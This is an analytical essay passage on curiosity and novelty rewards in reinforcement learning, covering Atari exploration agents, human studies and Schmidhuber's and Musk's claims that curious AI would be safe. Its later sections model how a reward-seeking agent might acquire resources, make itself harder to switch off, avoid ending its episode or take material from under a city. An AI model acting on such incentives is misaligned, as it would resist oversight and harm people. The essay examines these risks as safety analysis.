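*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* describes a similar contrast in a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. When rewarded for speed to the right, the robot learned only to run to the right. Under the maximum occupancy principle, it walked, jumped, turned and spun while avoiding falls, which ended the trial. Neither reward fades with time, but the robot can keep earning the speed reward by repeating the same movements, whereas under the maximum occupancy principle it gets less reward if its movements become predictable.

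Unlike empowerment, the principle doesn't require the agent's actions to accomplish anything. Eight switches connected to nothing give an agent zero empowerment, but an agent with α = 1 would earn eight bits per step by flipping them at random. The review gives the example of a gambler who would play forever at a roulette table with a vast number of possible bets. Such a gambler would still prefer a table with more bets.

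In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, the maximum occupancy reward correlated with information gain during learning, with a coefficient of at least 0.87. When the agent had a perfect model, information gain was zero, but the maximum occupancy reward stayed high wherever many actions were available.

These simulations show where agents go when the world is fixed. None of the agents could buy a processor, fit a new sensor or build anything, so we can't tell from the simulations how much an agent with a lasting reward would try to acquire. The preference for the source room is the closest evidence, but the agent only had to walk there.

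### Little Alchemy

In the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to see whether they make a new one. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and clay and life make a human. New elements stay in the player's inventory permanently. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 29,493 players who tried about 4.7 million combinations. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements, but 16 players made more than 10,000 attempts. The game gives no prizes, so it is a reasonable place to look for intrinsic motives.

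The researchers compared two explanations of what players try next. Under the first, players prefer elements they have rarely used. Each element has an uncertainty value

U = √( log T / (t + 1) )

where *T* is the number of attempts so far and *t* is the number of times the player has used that element. After 100 attempts, using natural logarithms, an unused element has a value of about 2.1 and one used nine times has a value of about 0.7. Under the second explanation, players prefer to make elements that lead to many others. A human can lead to 83 elements and an alien to only one, a UFO, so the human has an empowerment value of 83 and the alien a value of 1. (This is a simple count, not the channel capacity that defines empowerment for artificial agents.)

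Players do not know the true list of combinations, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate what a person might guess from the elements' names. A mixture of the two explanations described players' choices best. Players also tended to use a new element immediately if it had a high empowerment value, but simulated players who chose at random did not.

The results on when people stopped playing are more relevant to satiation. Players were more likely to continue after making elements with high empowerment values (a regression coefficient of 0.41) and less likely to continue after merely succeeding (−0.31). The researchers suggest that people like to finish on a success, so they quit soon after one that leads to little else.

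A player who only wanted to see new elements would behave in much the same way as one with a lasting desire for options. Making a human is a good way to discover dozens of other things, so its empowerment value also measures how much the player can expect to find out. People could want options only as a means to discovery, and that desire would then disappear when there was nothing left to discover. A better test would offer a choice between an element that makes many things the player has already seen and one that makes a few new ones. It would also help to know whether people keep combining elements after finding all 720, but only nine players got that far.

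When Brändle and colleagues also ran the game without recognisable names, the preference for empowering elements vanished. This suggests that people need some idea of how the world works before they can seek options in it. The agents that stayed in the sink because they knew nothing about the other rooms had a similar problem.

### A machine to keep

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety more cleanly. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The fixed machine produced the same size of star from every slot. The adjustable machine had big, medium and small slots, and each produced a star of the matching size. The random machine produced all three sizes unpredictably. The formula for empowerment gives about 1.6 bits for the adjustable machine and zero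 for the other two.

Most adults understood how to use this control. When Yiu and colleagues added an extra small slot to each machine and asked for an extra small star, 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children used the correct slot on the adjustable machine. A second study tested 66 children and 60 adults. Each machine controlled either the size or the brightness of a star, while the other feature varied randomly. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 80 per cent of adults and 73 per cent of children chose the one that controlled size.

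In the first study, the researchers also asked which machine people would keep, either to "work to make new things" or to have more to play with.

| Group | Kept the adjustable machine for work | Kept it for play |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 59% |
| Children | 49% | 31% |

Work gives people another reason to want control, so the first column may mostly reflect an instrumental motive. Play is a better test of whether people value control for its own sake. Most adults still chose the adjustable machine for play, but the children split about evenly among the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain. The children had seen only nine stars come out of the random machine, so they could reasonably have suspected a pattern they had not yet found. However, their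 answers may also just have been less consistent than the adults' answers.

Yiu and colleagues describe some older experiments with better evidence that babies can keep seeking control after losing interest in its results. Babies learned to move a mobile or switch on a pattern of lights by kicking or turning their heads. They kept doing this after they had mostly stopped looking at the result, except for a quick glance to check that it had worked. They also smiled and cooed when their own actions reliably caused the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. They may have learned a little from the glance, so learning could still have been part of their motivation.

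In their experiment on learning progress, Ten and colleagues found that people also consider how much they are improving when choosing what to practise. Human curiosity may therefore combine rewards that fade with rewards that last, so it would be risky to use human behaviour to predict how a machine with only one kind would behave.

Neither the game nor the star machines involved acquisition on any scale. *Little Alchemy 2* players could collect elements without paying for them or taking them from anyone, and Yiu's participants each chose one machine for free. To test whether a desire for control is resource-satiable, researchers would have to offer people more machines, up to a hundred, charge for each one, and see when they stopped buying.

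## Never Give Up: why game-playing agents were given rewards that do not fade

Engineers usually want an exploration bonus to fade so that the agent ends up pursuing the task reward. But around 2019, researchers working on the hardest Atari games began to see the fading as a problem, and some of them built agents with bonuses that last.

### Two bonuses that shrink

The square-root bonus described earlier requires counting how often the agent has seen each observation. A video game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) gets around this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If seeing a screen once makes the model much more confident of seeing it again, the screen must be fairly new. With ρ as the screen's probability before the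 viewing and ρ′ as its probability just after, the paper defines a "pseudo-count"

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent, *N* is about 1.9, so the agent treats the screen as one it has seen about twice. The bonus is

b = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms, most earlier agents scored close to zero. An agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. Bellemare and colleagues also warn against bonuses that fade too quickly. They show that information gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, and a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) implies that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

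Random network distillation, one of the alternatives in the grid-puzzle experiment, measures familiarity without counting. Its bonus for a screen *x* is

b(x) = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

where *f* is the fixed random network, which turns the screen into a list of numbers, and f̂ is the network that learns to predict that list from the screens the agent sees. (Each screen has one correct answer, which removes the usual cause of the noisy TV problem.) Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, reported an average score of 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. They note that the reward disappears over time, so the agent must learn to collect it while it lasts, because each rewarded screen is a stepping stone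 to the next.

*Montezuma's Revenge* may have made these bonuses look better than they are. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several of them using the same learning algorithm and amount of experience. The newer bonuses did little or no better than older ones in *Montezuma's Revenge*. On five of six hard games, agents with a bonus did about as well as an agent that occasionally takes a random action.

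### Losing the trail

*Go-Explore* (2019) illustrates a problem with fading rewards, called detachment, using an agent that can explore two mazes. The agent explores part of the west maze, drifts into the east maze and explores all of that. By then it has used up the exploration bonus around the west entrance. It would have to cross ground that earns nothing to reach the unexplored part of the west maze, so it never goes back.

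Detachment requires both a fading reward and a poor memory. If a fresh room is worth 1 and lies 20 steps down a corridor that no longer gives any reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should still value the trip at about 0.82. The knowledge-seeking agent would go, because it plans ahead with a model of its world. The Atari agents have no such model. They learn from experience what each action tends to earn, and after a long time in the east maze their networks may have lost what they learned about the west.

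One old remedy is to let the reward recover. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points to Dyna-Q+, an agent Richard Sutton designed in 1990, whose bonus for visiting a place grows with the time since its last visit there.

### How Never Give Up works

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built an agent whose reward recovers at the start of every episode, meaning every new play of the game. The agent computes it in five steps:

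1. A network turns each screen into a short list of numbers. It learns to do this by guessing, from two successive screens, which action the agent took. Passing traffic doesn't help with the guess, so the network tends to leave it out.
2. The agent stores these lists in a memory that starts each episode empty.
3. It compares the current list with the most similar ones in memory to estimate *n*, the number of times it has been somewhere like this during the episode. The per-episode reward is 1/√n.
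4. Random network distillation supplies a lifetime factor, α, which is above 1 for screens that are less familiar than average. The agent raises any value below 1 to 1 and lowers any value above 5 to 5.
5. It multiplies the two numbers.

In symbols, the reward is

r = (1/√n) · min{ max{α, 1}, 5 }

Suppose the agent passes through a room four times in every episode, and α starts at 3. The table compares the agent's reward with a square-root bonus based on its lifetime visits to the room.

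| Visit | Lifetime count bonus | Per-episode reward | Lifetime factor | Never Give Up reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, first | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Episode 1, fourth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Episode 10,000, first | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Episode 10,000, fourth | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Emptying the memory between episodes brings the per-episode reward back to 1. The lifetime factor that multiplies this reward has a minimum of 1, so it cannot shrink the product towards zero. The agent's reward therefore fades within an episode but returns in the next, and its undiscounted total grows for as long as the agent keeps playing. A very long episode would have a similar effect even without the reset, because the memory has a limited size and overwrites its oldest entries.

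To keep this lasting reward from competing with the score, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues train 32 policies in a single network, each with its own weight on novelty, from 0 to 0.3. They report scores from the policy with a weight of 0, which gets no reward for novelty but uses what the network learned from the others.

### What the lasting part added

In *Pitfall!*, an agent can cross many rooms before it scores any points. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, no earlier agent had achieved a positive score in the game without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Their agent crossed 14 rooms before its first points and averaged 8,400, compared with about 6,500 for a human.

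They also trained agents with only one part of the reward. The first four rows below use a single policy.

| Novelty reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Private Eye* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 | 2,000 |
| Fading only (random network distillation) | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 | 2,700 |
| Per-episode only | 3,000 | 15,200 | 40,600 | 46 |
| Both | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 | 876 |
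| Both, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 | 1,700 |

The lasting part of the reward accounted for the improvement in *Pitfall!*, where the fading part may have lowered the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, most of the improvement came from the fading part, and in *Venture* the agent with only the lasting part scored almost nothing. Each average covers just three runs, and the 15,200 average has a spread of 9,400 either way. The two parts also measure novelty differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fading.

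Over all 57 Atari games, a lasting novelty reward gave no general advantage. Never Give Up beat the human benchmark in 51 games. R2D2, the agent it extends, has no novelty reward and beat the benchmark in 52, with a higher median score.

### The coin that ends the game

Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, was an attempt to fix such weaknesses. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one of them in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Reaching a coin earns the agent one point and ends the episode. A policy with a high weight on novelty learns to avoid the coin and visit the other squares. With a weight of 0.3 and no discounting, four new squares are worth more than the coin.

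"Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" reports that seeking novelty conflicts with scoring in *Surround*. A player who traps the opponent scores and goes back to the start, while one who keeps wandering sees new positions. Never Give Up played this game about as badly as a random policy. In another task, where the agent had to fetch a coin, even the policy that ignored novelty struggled to learn as the weight on novelty rose, because one network had to represent two very different sets of values.

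Agent57 uses separate networks for score and novelty, and a controller that picks one of the 32 policies before each episode based on which have recently earned the most points. In *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider* and two other games, the controller started with exploratory policies and later switched to ones that put less weight on novelty. In *Hero*, it generally chose policies with a high novelty weight throughout. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, although it needed 78 billion frames to do so in *Skiing*. A version of R2D2 with a similar controller, which adjusted only the discount factor, beat the benchmark in 54 games without any novelty reward.

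### Was fading the real fault?

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) ran a cleaner comparison in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*. Their agents had to cross a series of rooms with lava walls, and both bonuses depended on the agent's position on the map. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N. The per-episode bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 after that. A perfect run earns close to 1.

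When the map was always the same, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 and the per-episode bonus 0.83. When every episode had a new map, the lifetime bonus scored 0.00 and the per-episode bonus 0.87. The lifetime bonus was low in the top-left corner if the agent had visited it in earlier episodes, even when a new map had put something different there. However, when the researchers counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 on new maps and the per-episode bonus only 0.59. In this case, the lifetime bonus had failed because positions did not distinguish new places from old ones, and a better description of the places fixed the problem.

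Fading can also help an agent solve a task. On a map with several corridors, most of them dead ends, the agent with the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 and the agent with the per-episode bonus scored 0.10. The first agent used up the reward in one corridor and moved on to the next. The second could earn the same reward by exploring the same dead end in every episode.

A better memory can prevent detachment without a lasting reward. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it and explores from there, so it cannot lose track of the west maze. It averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 6,954 in *Pitfall!*. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Never Give Up, because the program was tested under a stricter rule in which the game sometimes repeats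 the previous action. In the main experiments, the program returned to a situation by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot in a real building could not do.

### Bonuses for language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same problem that *Montezuma's Revenge* posed. In a typical reasoning task, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, the model gets a reward only for a correct final answer, not for the steps before it. Most exploration comes from randomness in how the model picks its next word. The survey lists five ways to increase exploration, including rewarding novelty and giving the model problems in order of difficulty.

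The new bonuses differ in what they reward. *CDE* (2025) takes its curiosity signals from the model that writes the answers and from the networks that predict how well those answers will do. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards variety, using the model's internal representation of each answer. It adapts a formula that, in the simplest case, gives 1/(*n* + 1) to an answer that resembles *n* earlier ones. This bonus shrinks over training if the developer keeps every past answer for comparison, but it resets, as in Never Give Up, if the developer clears the list for each new batch.

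*Count Counts* (2025) bases its bonus on how uncertain the model's future reward is. A bonus on every word would encourage aimless exploration, so the method removes the bonus from irrelevant text, such as computer code in a mathematics problem when the model cannot run it, and from isolated words with a high bonus. It then standardises the remaining bonuses and multiplies them by a coefficient so that they cannot outweigh the reward for correct answers.

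Standardising limits the bonus but can also stop it from fading. It usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so bonuses of 4 and 2 become +1 and −1, as do bonuses of 0.04 and 0.02. The model's uncertainty could therefore fall a hundredfold without changing the size of the bonus used in training, unless the developer lowers the coefficient. Burda and colleagues likewise divide their bonus by a running estimate of its spread, which would offset some of the fading.

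To find out whether lasting curiosity works better than fading curiosity in language models, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether the list of past answers is ever cleared. Without that comparison, even a clear improvement from one of these bonuses would not answer the question.

### What developers have reason to build

If an agent performs worse because its curiosity runs out, its developers have a reason to make the curiosity last. This happened with Never Give Up, whose designers called vanishing novelty a fundamental limitation of earlier methods and gave their agent a novelty reward that does not fade. A safety plan that relied on curiosity fading could fail if developers made the same choice, and they might be thinking only about benchmark scores when they made it.

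Curiosity that never fades can also get in the way of the task, as the coin example shows. In several games, Agent57's controller turned down the novelty reward because that earned more points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest, as future work on Never Give Up, letting the agent stop exploring once exploration no longer improves its score. If detachment comes partly from poor memory, agents that remember and plan better should have less need of a lasting reward. The case for a lasting reward is stronger where the world keeps changing, as in the simulations where a valuable item appeared late.

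A lasting novelty reward also differs from a reward for owning things. Suppose an agent with the Never Give Up reward spends an episode of 10,000 steps in the room of switches and lamps, with exact counts and a lifetime factor of 1. Eight switches give it 256 patterns of lamps, so it has to produce each one about 39 times and earns roughly 2,850. With 14 switches, there are 16,384 patterns, so it can make a new one at every step and earn 10,000. A fifteenth switch would not increase this total, but it would give an agent rewarded for empowerment another bit at every step.

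This agent gains more from extra time than from extra switches. With 20 switches it has over a million patterns to try, so an episode ten times as long would earn ten times as much reward. Like the agent that walks around the coin, it has a reason to avoid anything that would end the episode, including finishing its task.

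## A curious AI in a world too large to finish learning

Schmidhuber's agents lose interest in anything they have finished learning, yet he expects curious AIs to spread through the galaxy. These ideas are compatible because an agent bored with one subject can move on to another, and the universe contains a great many. Even if the reward for each subject fades as the agent learns it, the agent could therefore keep acquiring resources as long as most of the world remains unlearned.

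### Schmidhuber's forecasts

At the WIRED2016 conference, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. He expected AI to colonise the galaxy a few million years later, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, whose title gives the wrong date. He described these AIs as scientists that would explore out of curiosity and set their own goals. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that in a June 2017 speech he cut the time needed to cover the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years and said the process would start this century.

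His usual reason is that computers and robots need matter and energy, nearly all of which lies outside the biosphere. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2018, he called it "inconceivable" that AIs would not expand. In November 2024, in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he told an audience that AIs with their own goals would go where the resources are "to build more and even bigger AIs". He is still working towards such machines. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* announced in September 2026 that he was joining the Tokyo company as chief scientific adviser and would take part in its research on self-improving AI.

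Schmidhuber's forecast also includes boredom. In the 2018 interview, he said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, but that "once they understand it, they lose interest." After that, he expects AIs to find other AIs the most interesting sources of information.

If he is right, expansion creates more to learn. An agent might learn all it can about frogs, and its reward for studying any one subject would fade. But a society of AIs that keep learning also keeps changing, and every new AI gives the others something else to study, so the total reward would never run out. More matter and energy would mean more AIs, and so more learning reward for each of them.

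There may be less to learn than there seems. Earlier in the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Schmidhuber argued that a short program might compute the universe's entire history, although nobody has proved this. If that program were 1,000 bits long, an agent rewarded for information gain would receive only about 1,000 bits of reward for identifying it. But an ordinary computer could not use the program to predict what a particular frog will do next, because running it that far would take too long. An agent with limited computing power that is rewarded for compression progress could keep finding useful shortcuts long after it knew the laws of physics.

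Schmidhuber has also given a reason for expansion unrelated to curiosity. In an email interview from 2011 or earlier, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that users would give AIs many conflicting goals, and that physical resources would partly determine which of these AIs multiplied. If one AI is content with a single asteroid and a rival is not, the rival will probably end up with most of the asteroids, whatever it uses them for. On this view, making one design satiable achieves little unless somebody also restrains the others.

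This depends on there being many rivals. One reader of the interview noticed that Schmidhuber also expected very rapid self-improvement, and asked why the first AI to improve itself would not take over. If it did, its goals would matter far more than competition among its successors.

### Why he expects people to be safe

Schmidhuber thinks AIs' curiosity will protect people at first, and their boredom will do so later. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (December 2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" until they understood life and civilisation. Then they would emigrate to places with more sunlight and have little to do with people. In 2018 he called this protection "through lack of interest".

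He supports this with comparisons to animals. In a 2017 BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that frogs are interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians, and that people do not kill ants for being less intelligent. He expects serious conflict only between beings that share a goal and have to fight over it.

In *Falling Walls*, an essay in Scientific American from autumn 2017, Schmidhuber expected only some AIs to stay fascinated with life until they understood it, while most would be more interested in space. Curiosity would therefore not protect people from most AIs, even early on, and people would have to rely on the AIs' indifference.

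An AI that is indifferent to people has less reason to harm them, but also less reason to be careful. It could harm them without meaning to, as a builder kills frogs by draining a pond. Schmidhuber acknowledged in the interview with The Hindu that people have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew about. His own test for conflict seems to apply here, since AIs that need matter and energy to compute would need some of the same resources that people use for food and heating.

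He could reply that space has far more of everything. This is true, but resources on Earth would still be useful to an AI, and it could get them sooner. How much that matters depends on what the AI gains by learning faster.

### What speed is worth

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for every bit it learns. It learns one bit a day and discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per day. It can instead spend ten days acquiring equipment, learning nothing during that time, and then learn ten bits a day.

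If the world contains 1,000 bits to learn, an agent that starts learning immediately has a discounted reward of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 100

An agent that gets the equipment starts ten days late, which multiplies everything by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. It then earns ten units a day for 100 days:

0.99¹⁰ × 10 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 573

Both agents learn 1,000 bits, so their undiscounted total reward is the same. But the equipment makes the discounted total nearly six times as large. An agent that discounts future reward still wants to reach its maximum sooner, even when its lifetime reward has a ceiling, as was proved for the knowledge-seeking agent and the fixed test.

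In a small enough world, the agent does better not to acquire the equipment. With only five bits to learn, starting immediately is worth about 4.9. Getting the equipment first would let the agent learn all five bits in one day, but the ten-day delay lowers their value to about 4.5. The equipment is worth getting only if at least 23 bits remain. An agent that had already learned 97 per cent of the 1,000-bit world would have 30 bits left, so it would still do better to stop learning and get the equipment.

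The agent may also acquire equipment more than once. The table assumes that each round takes another ten days and makes learning another ten times faster, and that the agent acquires all its equipment before it starts learning.

| Rounds of acquisition | 5 bits to learn | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 573 | 904 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 782 | 8,179 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 740 | 73,967 |
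| 4 | 3.3 | 669 | 424,107 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 605 | 578,494 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 547 | 547,157 |

The agent with 1,000 bits should stop after two rounds and the agent with a million bits after five. Each stops when it could learn its entire world in ten days. So there is a point at which more equipment is useless, but it rises in proportion to the size of the world, and the agent with a million bits passes up further equipment only when it learns 100,000 times as fast as it did originally. If learning speed depends on hardware, that could be a great deal of hardware. (Real acquisition would probably get slower as the easy resources ran out, so a real agent might stop earlier.)

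Without discounting, an agent that can count on finishing gains nothing by learning faster. It gets 1,000 units whether it finishes learning in 110 days or 1,000, so it has no reason to get the equipment, and even a small drawback would put it off. But if it will run for only 500 days, it can learn 500 bits without the equipment and all 1,000 with it.

A risk of permanent shutdown has the same effect as discounting, so it can make a perfectly patient agent hurry. If there is a one per cent chance each day that somebody switches the agent off, later bits are less likely to arrive, and the expected rewards are again about 100 and 573.

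The agent could also spend the ten days making itself harder to switch off. If this cut the daily risk from one per cent to a tenth of one per cent, its expected reward would be about 572 without any new equipment, almost exactly the same as with a tenfold increase in speed.

Schmidhuber advises against discounting, so his agents should not care about speed for its own sake. They would still have reasons to expand if their lives were limited, if rivals could interrupt them, or if a distant place held something they could not learn at home. The last reason matters most to a patient agent. A telescope that reveals another 1,000 bits raises the agent's undiscounted total by 1,000, however long the agent has to wait.

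Patience also affects where the agent looks for resources. Suppose it could get the same equipment in ten days from material on Earth or in 100 days from an asteroid. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the first plan is worth 573 and the second about 232. If the asteroid plan took more than about six months, the agent would do better to keep its old equipment. A probe sent to the nearest star could not report back for more than eight years, even at the speed of light, so a discovery of a trillion bits there would be worth less than a tenth of a unit today.

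An agent this impatient would have a strong reason to take whatever was close at hand, but it would not colonise the galaxy. A patient agent might go to the stars, and it could leave Earth alone while it built its factories elsewhere. Schmidhuber's forecast of distant expansion and his hope that people will be left in peace are both most plausible for patient agents that nobody is threatening to interrupt. The rivalry he predicts among AIs makes such agents less likely.

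### Musk's maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. In an audio discussion on Twitter, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", and called this the best approach to AI safety he could think of, as Dezeen reported from Reuters. Fortune (2023) quotes a longer version, in which he said of the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids that "probably all of them combined are not as interesting as humanity."

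Musk preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could become the opposite.

Musk's later statements are more cautious. In July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In a mid-2026 interview with *The Economist*, described in *Najodważniejsza prognoza Muska* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, he said it would be vain to think he could control an AI far more intelligent than himself. He suggested that competing companies should test each other's new models and be able to recommend holding one back, a safeguard whose success would not depend on what the models found interesting.

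Musk expects people to survive because AIs will stay interested in humanity, while Schmidhuber expects them to survive because AIs will eventually lose interest. *Some quotes & few personal opinions*, a forum comment on the launch of xAI, disputes Musk's premise, suggesting that a curious AI might prefer to cover the Earth with other AIs and study their society, next to which people could seem dull. Schmidhuber also expects AIs to find each other more interesting than people, but he thinks most of them will be in space.

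### Being interesting is not enough

Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that scientists' interest in fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half the population suffer and the other half happy to compare them. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, an undated forum post, gives milder examples. An AI might leave some people in poverty to see how they coped, or stop ageing in only part of the population to watch a society with an immortal elite.

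These are guesses about what an AI would find interesting, but the point does not depend on them. Unless the designers add something else, a reward for learning depends only on how much the agent learns, so an experiment that hurts people is rewarded the same as one that does not if both yield the same number of bits.

Musk's side has some merit. People are the only known example of a technological civilisation, and an AI that destroyed them could never run another experiment on them. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids irreversible traps for a similar reason. Some facts may also be available only from people who are free to act normally, just as zoologists learn things from wild chimpanzees that they could not learn from caged ones. A patient, curious agent might therefore want to keep at least part of humanity undisturbed for a long time.

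It would not need eight billion people for this, though. Alexander suggests that an AI might learn more, with fewer resources, by dissecting a few thousand and simulating the rest. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient use of resources for producing truths. Musk's comparison with Mars does not answer this objection, because an AI may well learn more from a city than from an equal area of Martian desert, and even more from whatever it could build in the city's place.

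In the model of learning speed, suppose the equipment takes ten days to build from material under a city or 100 days from material elsewhere, and the agent has 1,000 bits to learn that do not involve the city. Taking the material under the city is worth 573 bits after discounting. Leaving the city alone is worth at most about 366, even if the city is endlessly interesting, because the agent has to wait 100 days for the equipment and can then learn only ten bits a day. An agent that did not discount and faced no risk of interruption would lose nothing by waiting and would gain whatever the city could teach it.

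### When the agent moves on

Musk treats being interesting as a fixed property of people. In Schmidhuber's theory, it depends on what the observer already knows and lasts only while the observer keeps finding shorter ways to describe the subject. An AI could therefore find people interesting in its first year and lose interest in the same people by its tenth.

Alexander compares this to experiments on rats. Scientists have sometimes set up colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, including one that measured how long rats would struggle before drowning. An AI that helped people flourish because it was curious about the results would likewise have no reason to continue once it could predict them.

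It is hard to judge how soon this would happen. People keep inventing things, so there may always be something new to learn about them. But a learning agent compares its options, and it may learn more from its first conversation with a new kind of AI than from its billionth with a person. People would then be safe only if the agent gave up nothing by leaving them alone, and it might have a use for the land they live on.

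The fading that makes curiosity look safe in a small world is therefore a weakness in Musk's plan. An agent that has finished learning everything has no learning reward left to gain from anyone's resources. But if it has finished learning only about people, it has lost its only reason to keep them around, and it still has a great deal to gain from using their resources to learn about the rest of the universe.

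### Choosing the right curiosity

The discussion so far assumes that Musk's company could build the AI he described. Alexander doubts it, because training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. An AI might explore ruined cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune because it aims to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It would pass any test of curiosity. But like the agent that stays in a dark room, it might later empty the solar system if it became powerful enough, since an empty one is easy to know completely.

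He also predicts that most formal definitions of curiosity will have some dull thing that satisfies them extremely well, such as the encryption device for compression progress.

The formal definitions may also miss what people mean by "curiosity". *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes that a child who loves dinosaurs may have no interest in history homework, and that most of us would rather hear gossip about a friend than the number of valence electrons in carbon. Human curiosity is selective in ways that reflect human values. Musk hoped to avoid choosing a morality, but anyone who wants an AI to share people's curiosity has to decide whose interests it should share and which ones.

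xAI's experience with its chatbot Grok gives some support to these doubts. According to If Anyone Builds It, when the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that the fault lay deeper than the instructions. The episode shows how poorly a developer can control a model's behaviour with a short description of an ideal. It is not a test of a curiosity reward, because an instruction to a chatbot is a different thing from a reward for learning.

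Inferring the reward behind curious behaviour is just as hard. An agent that spends its time working out how a test is scored doesn't necessarily have a curiosity reward, since understanding the scorer is also a good way to get a high score.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it started to dissect people. If he instead built an AI with curiosity as its only goal, he could not reverse that decision.

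## What an agent does once its goal is satisfied

A curious agent that has learned everything within reach gets no more reward from staying where it is, so it gives up no reward by leaving. An agent whose goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees has a reason to preserve the situation once the room reaches that temperature, because almost any change would make things worse. We can call the curious agent bored and the heating agent content. If we want a satisfied machine to stop acquiring things, we should aim for contentment, which some rewards can produce, though not always reliably.

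### Rewards for returning to a set point

Animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward. Each quantity has an ideal level, its set point, and the animal's "drive" measures how far it is from all its set points:

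D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the current level of quantity *i*, hᵢ* is its set point, and *m* and *n* are numbers that the modeller chooses. If an outcome, such as a meal, changes the levels by *K*, its reward is the drop in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

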